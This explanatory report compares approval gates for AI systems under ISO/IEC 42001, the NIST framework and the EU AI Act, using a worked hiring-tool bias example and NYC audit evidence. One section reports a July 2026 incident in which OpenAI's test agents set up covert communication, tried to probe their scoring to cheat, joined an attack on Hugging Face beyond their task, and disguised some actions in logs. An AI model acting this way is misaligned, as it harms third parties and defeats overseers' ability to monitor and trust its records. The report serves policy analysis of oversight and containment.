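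| Risk register | The list of hazards and existing measures | New scores based on harm to people, and any missing risks to fundamental rights |
| Procedures for data, changes and records | Most of the text | Duties towards authorities, such as reporting serious incidents |
| Statement of Applicability | An overview of the company's controls | A check that no excluded control is needed for compliance |
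| NIST records of known limitations and residual risks | A first draft of the instructions for schools | Accuracy figures and the other information in Article 13 |

Test reports are probably the most valuable of these, because good tests are expensive and a company can use the same results for all three frameworks. They are also the easiest to misuse. If the company chose its threshold after seeing the results, the test does not comply with Article 9, and the company has to test again because changing the report will not fix the problem.

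The EU declaration of conformity, the database entry and the Act's monitoring plan have no real equivalent under ISO or NIST, so the company must produce them from scratch. It can fill much of the technical file with existing material.

Manufacturers of regulated products can also save work. According to the recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation, a medical device company whose conformity assessment covers its quality management can include the AI Act's requirements in the quality management system it already has under medical device law. The Commission must also request documents that combine the AI standards with those for particular products, which should reduce duplicate tests and paperwork. However, these documents are to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, and most of the Act's requirements do not yet have one.

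## How would one hiring tool fare under each framework?

Under all three frameworks, the vendor of a hiring tool would decide for itself whether the tool is ready for release. The main difference is what happens if it isn't. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, which are voluntary, the vendor's managers may relax their own criterion and release it anyway. Under the AI Act, it is illegal to sell a tool that does not meet the legal requirements, and authorities can order a recall and impose a fine.

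This case and its figures are invented. A software company in Ohio sells a tool that reads and ranks job applications. A private logistics company in the Netherlands wants to use it to choose whom to interview. The vendor plans to release the tool in the EU in January 2028, a month after the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

### The test

The vendor runs the tool on 2,000 old applications for similar jobs, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 300 men and 225 women.

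- Selection rate for men: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30
- Selection rate for women: 225 ÷ 1,000 = 0.225
- Ratio: 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 0.75

The vendor's release criterion is a ratio of at least 0.80, so the tool fails.

A different set of applications would have given a somewhat different ratio. The usual way to estimate this uncertainty uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of

√(1/225 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.076

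To get a 95 per cent confidence interval, the vendor divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.076), or about 1.16, which gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.87. The whole interval is below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between men and women. But the interval includes 0.80, so the true ratio could still meet the criterion.

The vendor finds that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women in the vendor's data. It retrains the tool and tests it on 2,000 new applications, because it used the first set to find the fault. This time the tool shortlists 300 men and 270 women. The ratio is 0.90, with an interval from about 0.78 to 1.03.

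### Which figure counts

Whether the retrained tool passes depends on what "at least 0.80" refers to.

| Rule | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| The measured ratio must be at least 0.80 | Fails (0.75) | Passes (0.90) |
| The lower end of the interval must be at least 0.80 | Fails (0.65) | Fails (0.78) |
| The upper end of the interval must be at least 0.80 | Passes (0.87) | Passes (1.03) |

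The rule about the upper end blocks a release only if the test gives strong evidence that the tool is below the threshold, so vendors benefit from running small tests. If the vendor had tested the tool on only 100 men and 100 women, and it had shortlisted 30 of the men and 15 of the women, the ratio would be 0.50. The tool would pass because the upper end of the interval would be 0.87.

The rule about the lower end puts the burden of proof on the vendor, which seems right for a tool that affects people's livelihoods. But even this rule is ambiguous. The 0.78 is the lower end of a two-sided interval. A one-sided 95 per cent limit, the kind used for the essay tool, is 0.801, so the retrained tool would just pass. The criterion therefore has to specify the measure, the confidence level and the type of interval, as well as the threshold.

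These details can matter more than the threshold. If the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men, it must shortlist 240 of 1,000 women to pass a rule based on the measured ratio, but 276 to pass one based on the lower end of the two-sided interval. A vendor could meet the stricter rule by running a larger test. If the selection rates stayed the same, about 1,400 applications from each sex would raise the lower end to 0.80.

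The criterion should also cover repeated tests. A tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 has a roughly even chance of passing a single test based on the measured ratio. If the vendor may test it three times, each time on fresh applications, the tool has about a seven in eight chance of passing at least once.

The tool ranks applicants, but the employer decides how far down the list to go. The vendor's test shortlisted more than a quarter of applicants, and the result may be different if the Dutch employer interviews only the top 5 per cent. For example, the top 100 of the 2,000 test applications might come from 60 men and 40 women, a ratio of 0.67. The vendor should test the cut-offs that employers are likely to use and state them in its instructions.

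### Where the 0.80 comes from

The vendor took its threshold from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a selection rate for any group that is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

Under the guidelines, this is a reason to look for more evidence, not a pass mark. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact must carry out a validation study to show that the procedure is related to the job. The vendor's criterion doesn't include such a study. A program that shortlisted people at random would have a ratio close to 1 and pass, although it would be useless for hiring. The vendor therefore needs another criterion for how well the tool identifies suitable applicants.

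The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, may soon rescind the guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC then sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The EEOC says rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies interpret them.

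Employers would still have reasons to calculate the ratio. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that liability for disparate impact, meaning neutral rules that disproportionately harm a protected group, will not disappear with the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical way to measure whether outcomes differ across groups, so it can be useful even without the four-fifths rule.

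The US guidelines never applied in the EU, where equality law sets no fixed ratio. The vendor can still use 0.80 there, but it needs a better reason than US practice. If its file cites only those guidelines, which no longer exist, an authority may well ask why 0.80 is appropriate for hiring in the Netherlands.

### Under ISO/IEC 42001

If the vendor is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, it needs its risk criteria, risk assessment, impact assessment, treatment plan and Statement of Applicability on file. The retraining belongs in the treatment plan. If the vendor has adopted the controls on testing and deployment, it also needs documented test measures and a deployment plan.

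The vendor's designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. They may lower the criterion to 0.75, which would let even the first version pass. An auditor could ask who changed the criterion and why, and whether the new number is consistent with the vendor's own policy and impact assessment, but could not insist on 0.80.

If the vendor releases the first version while its criterion is still 0.80, it breaks its own rules. If it has adopted the deployment control, it also no longer conforms to the standard and has to correct the failure. An auditor may find this at the next annual visit if the hiring tool is in the sample. The vendor could eventually lose its certificate, but the certifier cannot stop it from selling the tool.

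A vendor that sets a strict criterion and misses it has a problem with its auditor that it could have avoided by setting a looser one. A company that worries mainly about its certificate may therefore prefer a loose criterion.

### Under the NIST framework

A vendor that follows the NIST framework would record its risk tolerance, the test results and its decision under Manage 1.1 on whether deployment should proceed. NIST lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk, in Manage 1.3. The vendor could use any of them:

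- **Mitigate:** retrain the tool, as it did.
- **Avoid:** remove the ranking and sell a searchable database of applications instead.
- **Transfer:** make employers responsible, by contract, for checking the ratio and paying any damages.
- **Accept:** release the first version and tell employers that its ratio was 0.75.

Transferring the risk may protect the vendor, but it does not help a woman whom the tool wrongly rejects. NIST also recommends that the vendor consider alternatives without AI (Manage 2.1). A standard scoring form for recruiters might be enough for an employer with 40 applicants per vacancy.

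The vendor's executives are responsible for the decision, though they could delegate it to the product team. They may also relax the criterion. Doing so because the launch date is close would be a poor use of the Playbook's advice on adjusting risk tolerances, but NIST would not find out or intervene.

If the vendor releases the tool despite missing its criterion, it has no NIST certificate to lose, but it could face consequences from its customers. An employer that sees the ratio of 0.75 in the vendor's records might refuse to buy the tool. If the vendor promised an employer a ratio of at least 0.80 in their contract, the employer may have a claim for breach. A contract can therefore make a voluntary criterion legally binding, but only between the two companies.

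### Why the tool is high-risk under the AI Act

Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's draft guidelines include a very similar example to this tool, a system that compares applicants with a job description and gives recruiters a ranking they can override. Under the guidelines, that system is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the recruiters' decision.

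The draft guidelines also state that human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so the vendor cannot avoid high-risk status by adding a button for recruiters to approve each shortlist. The exemption in Article 6(3) is unlikely to help either, since a tool that uses personal data to predict someone's suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling.

Some simpler products would qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's online examples include software that schedules interviews and software that organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search. An AI system that uses anonymised data to look for bias in past hiring decisions can also be exempt. But the vendor could not avoid the rules by splitting its tool into a CV reader and a ranking module. Under the draft guidelines, parts that work together to influence who gets a job count as one system.

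### What the vendor must do under the AI Act

The vendor must use internal control, so no notified body examines the tool. The technical file must describe how the vendor built the tool and looked for bias, which measures and thresholds it chose, and what the tests found. The other steps, from the quality management system to registration, are the same as for the essay tool.

The file should cover more than the comparison between men and women. Suppose the second test included 150 women over 50, and the retrained tool shortlisted 27 of them. Their selection rate would be 18 per cent, and its ratio to the rate for all men would be 0.60. The interval would be wide, from about 0.42 to 0.86, because the group is small. This result would not prove that the tool misses the threshold for older women, but the vendor should investigate before signing anything.

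Because the vendor is in Ohio, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the representative's tasks include verifying that the declaration and the technical file exist and that the vendor carried out the right assessment. The representative must end the arrangement and inform the authority if it has reason to think the vendor is breaking its obligations.

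An importer that brings the tool into the EU has to make similar checks, and may not put the tool on the market if it has sufficient reason to think the tool does not comply. These companies mostly check that documents exist, and neither has to repeat the test. Still, they give a foreign vendor's tool a little outside scrutiny that a Dutch vendor's tool might not get.

### Can the vendor relax its criterion under the AI Act?

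The vendor's managers may choose a new threshold appropriate for a hiring tool before a new test, but not after seeing the results. If the original criterion referred to the lower end of the interval, the retrained tool failed, because the lower end was 0.78. Switching to the measured ratio of 0.90 would then count as changing the threshold after the test, so the vendor would need to test again.

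A lower threshold would probably not justify releasing the first version, which had a ratio of 0.75. Article 9 requires the vendor to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the retrained version shows that a ratio of 0.90 is feasible. The vendor might be able to justify the first version if retraining had made the tool much worse at identifying suitable applicants, but it would have to document that trade-off.

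Unlike the voluntary frameworks, the EU AI Act can rule out a version of the tool that the vendor knows how to improve, even though the Act sets no numerical threshold for bias.

### What happens if the vendor releases it anyway

If the vendor signs a declaration for the version with a ratio of 0.75, an authority has to show that the vendor's judgement was inadequate. The vendor's own file would help, since it shows that the tool missed the release criterion and that a better version existed.

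Suppose the vendor has 120 employees and an annual turnover of €40 million. As a medium-sized company, it faces a maximum fine of 3 per cent of its turnover, or €1.2 million, rather than €15 million. An authority can also order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the tool. A recall might cost more than the fine if hundreds of employers had to stop using the tool at once.

### What the employer must do

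The Dutch employer normally does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment because it is a private company, whereas a municipal hospital using the same tool would. The employer must still follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the tool and tell applicants that it uses the tool to help make decisions about them. If current employees can apply for the jobs, it should inform them and their representatives before it starts using the tool. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

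These duties do not expressly require the employer to calculate the ratio for its own applicants. It should still try, because its applicants may differ from those in the vendor's test, but one vacancy will provide very little evidence. If the tool shortlists 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.67 and the interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.01. The vendor is better placed to notice a problem because it can combine results from many employers as part of its monitoring.

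The CE marking would not settle a rejected applicant's discrimination claim against the employer, even if the tool had passed every test in the vendor's file. EU equality law covers access to employment, and the Court of Justice applied it in *Feryn* (2008) to an employer's statements about people it might hire, as the Commission's draft guidelines note.

### How conformity assessment differs from voluntary review

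EU law requires each high-risk AI system to pass a conformity assessment before it is released in the EU. An organisation chooses whether to carry out a voluntary review, and it can change the rules it uses. The table compares the two in more detail.

| | Voluntary review under ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework | Conformity assessment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The organisation's own rules; for ISO risk assessments, also planned intervals and significant changes | Release of a high-risk system, or a substantial modification |
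| Object assessed | The organisation's processes for an ISO certificate; any system it chooses to review under NIST | One AI system and its intended purpose, together with the provider's quality management |
| Criterion | Limits that the organisation sets | Legal requirements, with numerical thresholds that the provider sets |
| Decider | Managers or staff whom the organisation chooses | The provider, or a notified body for some biometric systems and regulated products |
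| Effect of refusal | Whatever the organisation's rules specify | The provider may not lawfully release the system |
| Outside check | None required; an auditor samples records if the organisation wants an ISO certificate | None required before release under internal control, though authorities can investigate later; otherwise a notified body |
| Record | Internal documents, and a certificate if the organisation has one | A technical file and declaration, kept for ten years, and usually an entry in the EU database |
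| Renewal | Annual audits and recertification every three years for an ISO certificate; no fixed period under NIST | No expiry under internal control; up to four or five years for a notified body's certificate |

The three frameworks differ surprisingly little in who decides whether to deploy the hiring tool. The same manager could accept the remaining risk under ISO/IEC 42001, decide to proceed under the NIST framework and sign the EU declaration. None of the three requires that person to be independent of the team that built the tool. If the vendor has an ISO certificate, outside auditors may review it more regularly than the EU AI Act requires.

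The effect of a refusal differs much more. Managers who refuse to release the tool in a voluntary review can change the criterion the next day and approve it, but under the Act they cannot make a non-compliant tool legal this way. An authority can also overturn their approval years later, which no certifier or NIST official can do.

Under all three frameworks, the vendor picks the number for the criterion, so the law may be of little help in a dispute over whether 0.78 is good enough. But the Act does specify subjects that the vendor must examine. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against any it finds. A vendor using the NIST framework could skip the comparison between men and women and still say that it followed the parts it found useful.

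## Do general-purpose models and AI agents pass any gate?

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, does not undergo EU conformity assessment, but a high-risk system built on it does. For the most advanced models, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its reasons to the Commission's AI Office, but does not need the office's approval to release the model. In the United States, government testing before release is voluntary. These arrangements also do little to control experiments on unreleased models, which can cause harm. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

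### Why conformity assessment covers systems and not models

A conformity assessment evaluates a system against its intended purpose. The essay tool's purpose is to mark schoolwork. The language model inside it could also write poems or computer code, so no single measure of accuracy would fit it. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models and applies conformity assessment to the high-risk systems that companies build with them.

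An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions by itself, often over many steps. It needs a conformity assessment only if it is high-risk. An agent sold to rank job applicants would need one, but an agent that writes software normally would not, however capable it is.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. In a statement published with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice said they had expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission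 to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55(1). The provider must:

- evaluate the model to identify and reduce systemic risks
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model against cyberattacks and physical intrusion

None of these duties is an approval gate, because Article 55 does not specify who must judge the results or when. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills much of this gap and sets out how a provider can meet the four duties.

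The code is voluntary. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, an online summary of the drafting, reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing it in July 2025 and that Meta refused. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance another way. Signing makes compliance easier to show, but codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, according to the recitals to the European Union's 2026 regulation.

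### The safety framework and its risk tiers

A provider that signs the code writes a safety and security framework, which explains how the provider will assess systemic risks and what would make them acceptable. For each risk, the provider normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The framework also describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

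The provider must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before the release. It can see what limits the provider set, but probably has too little time to examine them closely.

The code also requires a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model and users may get around its safeguards. Suppose a developer's framework has a tier for models that solve at least 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks without help, and a new model solves 40 per cent. Outside experts later found ways to raise the scores of the developer's last three models by 6, 9 and 12 percentage points. If the developer adds the average of 9 points, the new model reaches 49 per cent and stays below the tier. If it adds the maximum of 12, the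 model reaches 52 per cent and needs the stricter safeguards. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so the developer can choose the margin but has to justify it.

### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a provider may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the provider must:

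1. hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary
2. add safeguards
3. identify and assess the risks again before it proceeds

This is an approval gate, and it is in some ways stricter than the Act's internal control because it covers development as well as release and specifies what must happen after a refusal. But the provider still judges its own model against its own criteria. The provider can also change those criteria by updating the framework, although it must record how and why and show the AI Office the new version.

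The code is more demanding about who is responsible for systemic risk. It divides that responsibility into four parts: overseeing the work, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and checking that the whole process is adequate. A large provider can comply, for example, by giving the support and monitoring role to an executive who is not also responsible for research or products. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST framework calls for this separation. However, the code does not require that executive to make the final release decision, so the head of product could still make it.

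The European Commission's report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets this part of the code, includes a detailed checklist for providers, and compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries.

### What the AI Office receives and what it can do

The provider must also write a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what would undermine its reasoning. The report includes the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also includes any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using such evaluators.

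The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the provider sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before the Office sees all the test results. A provider must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for proceeding, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

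The AI Office can act after release. It has had the power to enforce the rules for new models since 2 August 2026, and will have it from August 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It can demand information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

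The AI Office has further powers over the systems it supervises, such as agents that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises, seal its records and order it to explain the system. If the company refuses, it can face periodic penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €7.3 billion a year, or €20 million a day, could have to pay €1 million a day.

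These powers are useful only if the AI Office has enough experts. In their 2025 statement, the experts behind the code supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. The 2026 regulation requires "adequate resources" for the office but gives no number.

### Building a high-risk system on somebody else's model

Suppose the essay company rebuilds its tool on a language model that it reaches over the internet and cannot inspect. The company is still responsible for the tool's accuracy and fairness. It can repeat its usual tests, but good results may be misleading. If the test essays were published online, the model may have been trained on them and may mark new essays less accurately. The developer might also replace the model after the company has tested the tool.

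The company may not know what data the developer used, either. Article 10 requires training data to meet quality criteria, but for systems developed without training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data. The essay company could argue that it trained nothing, so the criteria cover only its test essays. An authority might reply that the tool relies on a trained model, whoever trained it. The wording seems to allow both readings, and the difference matters because biased training data could have caused the unfair marks.

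Under Article 53 of the Act, the model's provider must normally give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. Under Article 25(4), the essay company and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the help the company needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made clear that this requirement applies to suppliers of AI models. It applies even if the model is free to download under an open-source licence, although other open-source components are exempt.

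But the two companies have to negotiate the details. The amendments list specific help, such as information about known failures and access for testing, only when someone takes over the provider's role by changing an existing system. The essay company built its own tool, so it would have to ask for this help in the agreement. It should also ask for a fixed version of the model and notice of any change. A small company may find it hard to get such terms from one of the largest AI developers, and the developer may forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service.

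### Agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models by launching tens of thousands of agents. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

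OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents joined even though they had recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

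In the incident, agents also successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. If an approval gate relies on such logs, approval could therefore be based on a record that the system under test has altered.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from redactions disclosed in the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

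OpenAI described the events in its own report and at Black Hat, a security conference. According to METR, the Black Hat presentation also covered earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype.

### Does a gate at market entry come too late?

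A gate at market entry suits the essay tool because the company can test it on old essays without harming any pupils, and the tool starts to affect people only when a school uses it. The Hugging Face incident shows that some AI systems can cause harm before they reach that gate. The agents caused harm during a test, the stage that is supposed to produce the evidence for a decision on release.

One solution would be to require approval before a risky test. Approving every experiment could be slow, so a developer could instead approve a test environment once and reuse it until something changed. The approver would need to know whether the agents can reach the internet or one another, and how quickly staff can stop them.

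Such a gate might not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents and an approver could easily have believed they were isolated. Monitoring might have helped more. The agents set up the main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July, so staff had about three days to notice and stop them.

### Which framework would have applied in July 2026?

None of the three frameworks would have legally required OpenAI to get approval for the test. ISO/IEC 42001 would have applied only if OpenAI had adopted it and included this research in its management system. Even then, it would have required OpenAI to assess its risks and control its work, but not to approve each test.

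The NIST framework was the closest fit because it covers development and recommends safely halting work if severe harm is occurring. But the recommendation is voluntary and helps only if the developer notices the harm.

The AI Act's conformity assessment did not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally, not placing a high-risk system on the EU market. The rules for models with systemic risk are more relevant. Under the code of practice, a provider assesses risks throughout a model's life, including through lighter tests at points it chooses during development. It must also send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

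It is less clear how far the rules apply to a prototype that nobody has offered for sale in the EU. They would clearly matter for a released model, because a serious incident involving that model or a similar one is a reason to update its model report. Either way, the AI Office could not have enforced the rules at the time of the attack, because its powers began about three weeks later.

### The US practices of October 2026

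Three months after the incident, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance for this earlier stage. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

| Stage | Recommended practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
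| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the damage and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public |

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. No one outside has to be harmed, so an incident in which a developer's agents secretly exchanged messages could count even if they attacked nobody. The definition also covers near-misses, which can reveal weaknesses before they cause harm.

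Several recommendations fit the Hugging Face case closely. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict the agents' network access, and be able to stop them quickly. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings, and test the controls before relying on them.

The "Recover" practice comes closest to an approval gate. After an incident, the developer should establish that containment works before the agents resume. Testing the controls before the first run could serve a similar purpose. But neither step is mandatory unless a contract or another law requires it.

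### Government testing before release

The main US arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. It orders agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

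The NSA decides whether a model is covered, but a developer does not need the agency's approval to release it. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or preclearance. A developer could learn that its model is unusually good at hacking and still release it, though the government would have time to warn the operators of vulnerable systems.

It is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

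The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but those reasons are weaker for the rules on who gets early access.

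The secrecy could also affect oversight in the EU. Under the code of practice, a provider must tell the AI Office whether and how governments influence its decisions to proceed, but it may redact its model report if national security law requires it. The AI Office might therefore learn that the US government tested a model but not what the tests found.

Governments may also compete for early access. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it has no regulation to enforce. In September 2026 the White House wanted US agencies to review the two companies' new models before the institute did (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the companies agree and keep their launch dates, the institute will have less time to find problems before release.

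## Do approval gates stop unsafe systems?

Nobody knows yet how often approval gates stop unsafe AI systems. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and no published study appears to compare the harm done with and without ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. The closest evidence comes from a New York City law on hiring tools and a scandal over European breast implants. In both cases the checks missed serious problems, often because the rules did not require anyone to check where the problems were.

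### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing incidents at companies with and without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not show whether the standard prevents them, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. For example, if certified companies have two serious incidents per 100 systems and the others have five, but the certified companies had only two before they adopted the standard, then the standard did not cause the difference. Certified companies might also record more incidents because the standard requires them to look for problems, which would make them seem less safe than they are.

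A gate's successes are also hard to see. If the essay company cancels a version that marks some pupils unfairly, there is no harm to count, and the company has little reason to publicise the decision.

Knowing how often organisations' internal review boards refuse projects would help, but the figure would be hard to interpret. A board that refuses one project in fifty may be too lenient, or teams may fix or drop weak projects before the meeting. Researchers would also need to know what the board changed and how the approved systems performed later.

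Outsiders often lack even a reliable list of AI systems, so they can't calculate how often approval is refused. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit of AI in New York City's agencies. Risk reviews there were voluntary, and the city relied on agencies to report which tools they used.

The EU's start date may eventually allow a better comparison. Hiring tools released just before December 2027 can stay on the market without being assessed unless their design changes significantly, while similar tools released just afterwards must be assessed. Researchers could compare complaints about the two groups, though companies that hurry to beat the deadline may differ from those that wait.

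### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires employers to publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and race category by comparing selection rates, as under the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law has some parts of an approval gate, such as a trigger, evidence and a record, but it does not set a passing result or give anyone the power to refuse approval. It relies on publicity to push employers towards fairer tools.

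Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own use meets this test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation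 "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The law may have kept a few tools out of use. One employer told the researchers that, to comply with the law, it did not use automated tools for jobs in New York, though it used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a similar reaction. But there is no evidence that the abandoned tools were the biased ones. An employer might drop a fair tool to avoid the cost of an audit and return to human recruiters, whose bias no one is required to measure.

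### What the published audits contain

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from the audits were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason not to publish a poor ratio, because the fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, whereas the ratio could help an applicant win a much more expensive discrimination case.

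*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed a larger set of 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and found that 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can be much higher than the share of individual ratios below 0.8, which was nine in 386. If an audit reports 25 ratios and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below it is 1 − 0.97^25, or about 53 per cent.

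Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make:

Lowest possible selection rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Highest possible selection rate = (known selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

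Suppose a tool shortlists 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 per cent of applicants from the group with the highest selection rate. The reported ratio of selection rates is 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 0.89. Another 50 applicants did not state their race. If they all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150 and the ratio about 0.59. If the tool shortlisted them all, the ratio would be 1.33.

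On this assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, because the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. If they were distributed like the other applicants, the share would fall to 28 per cent. Even so, many of the audits cannot show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

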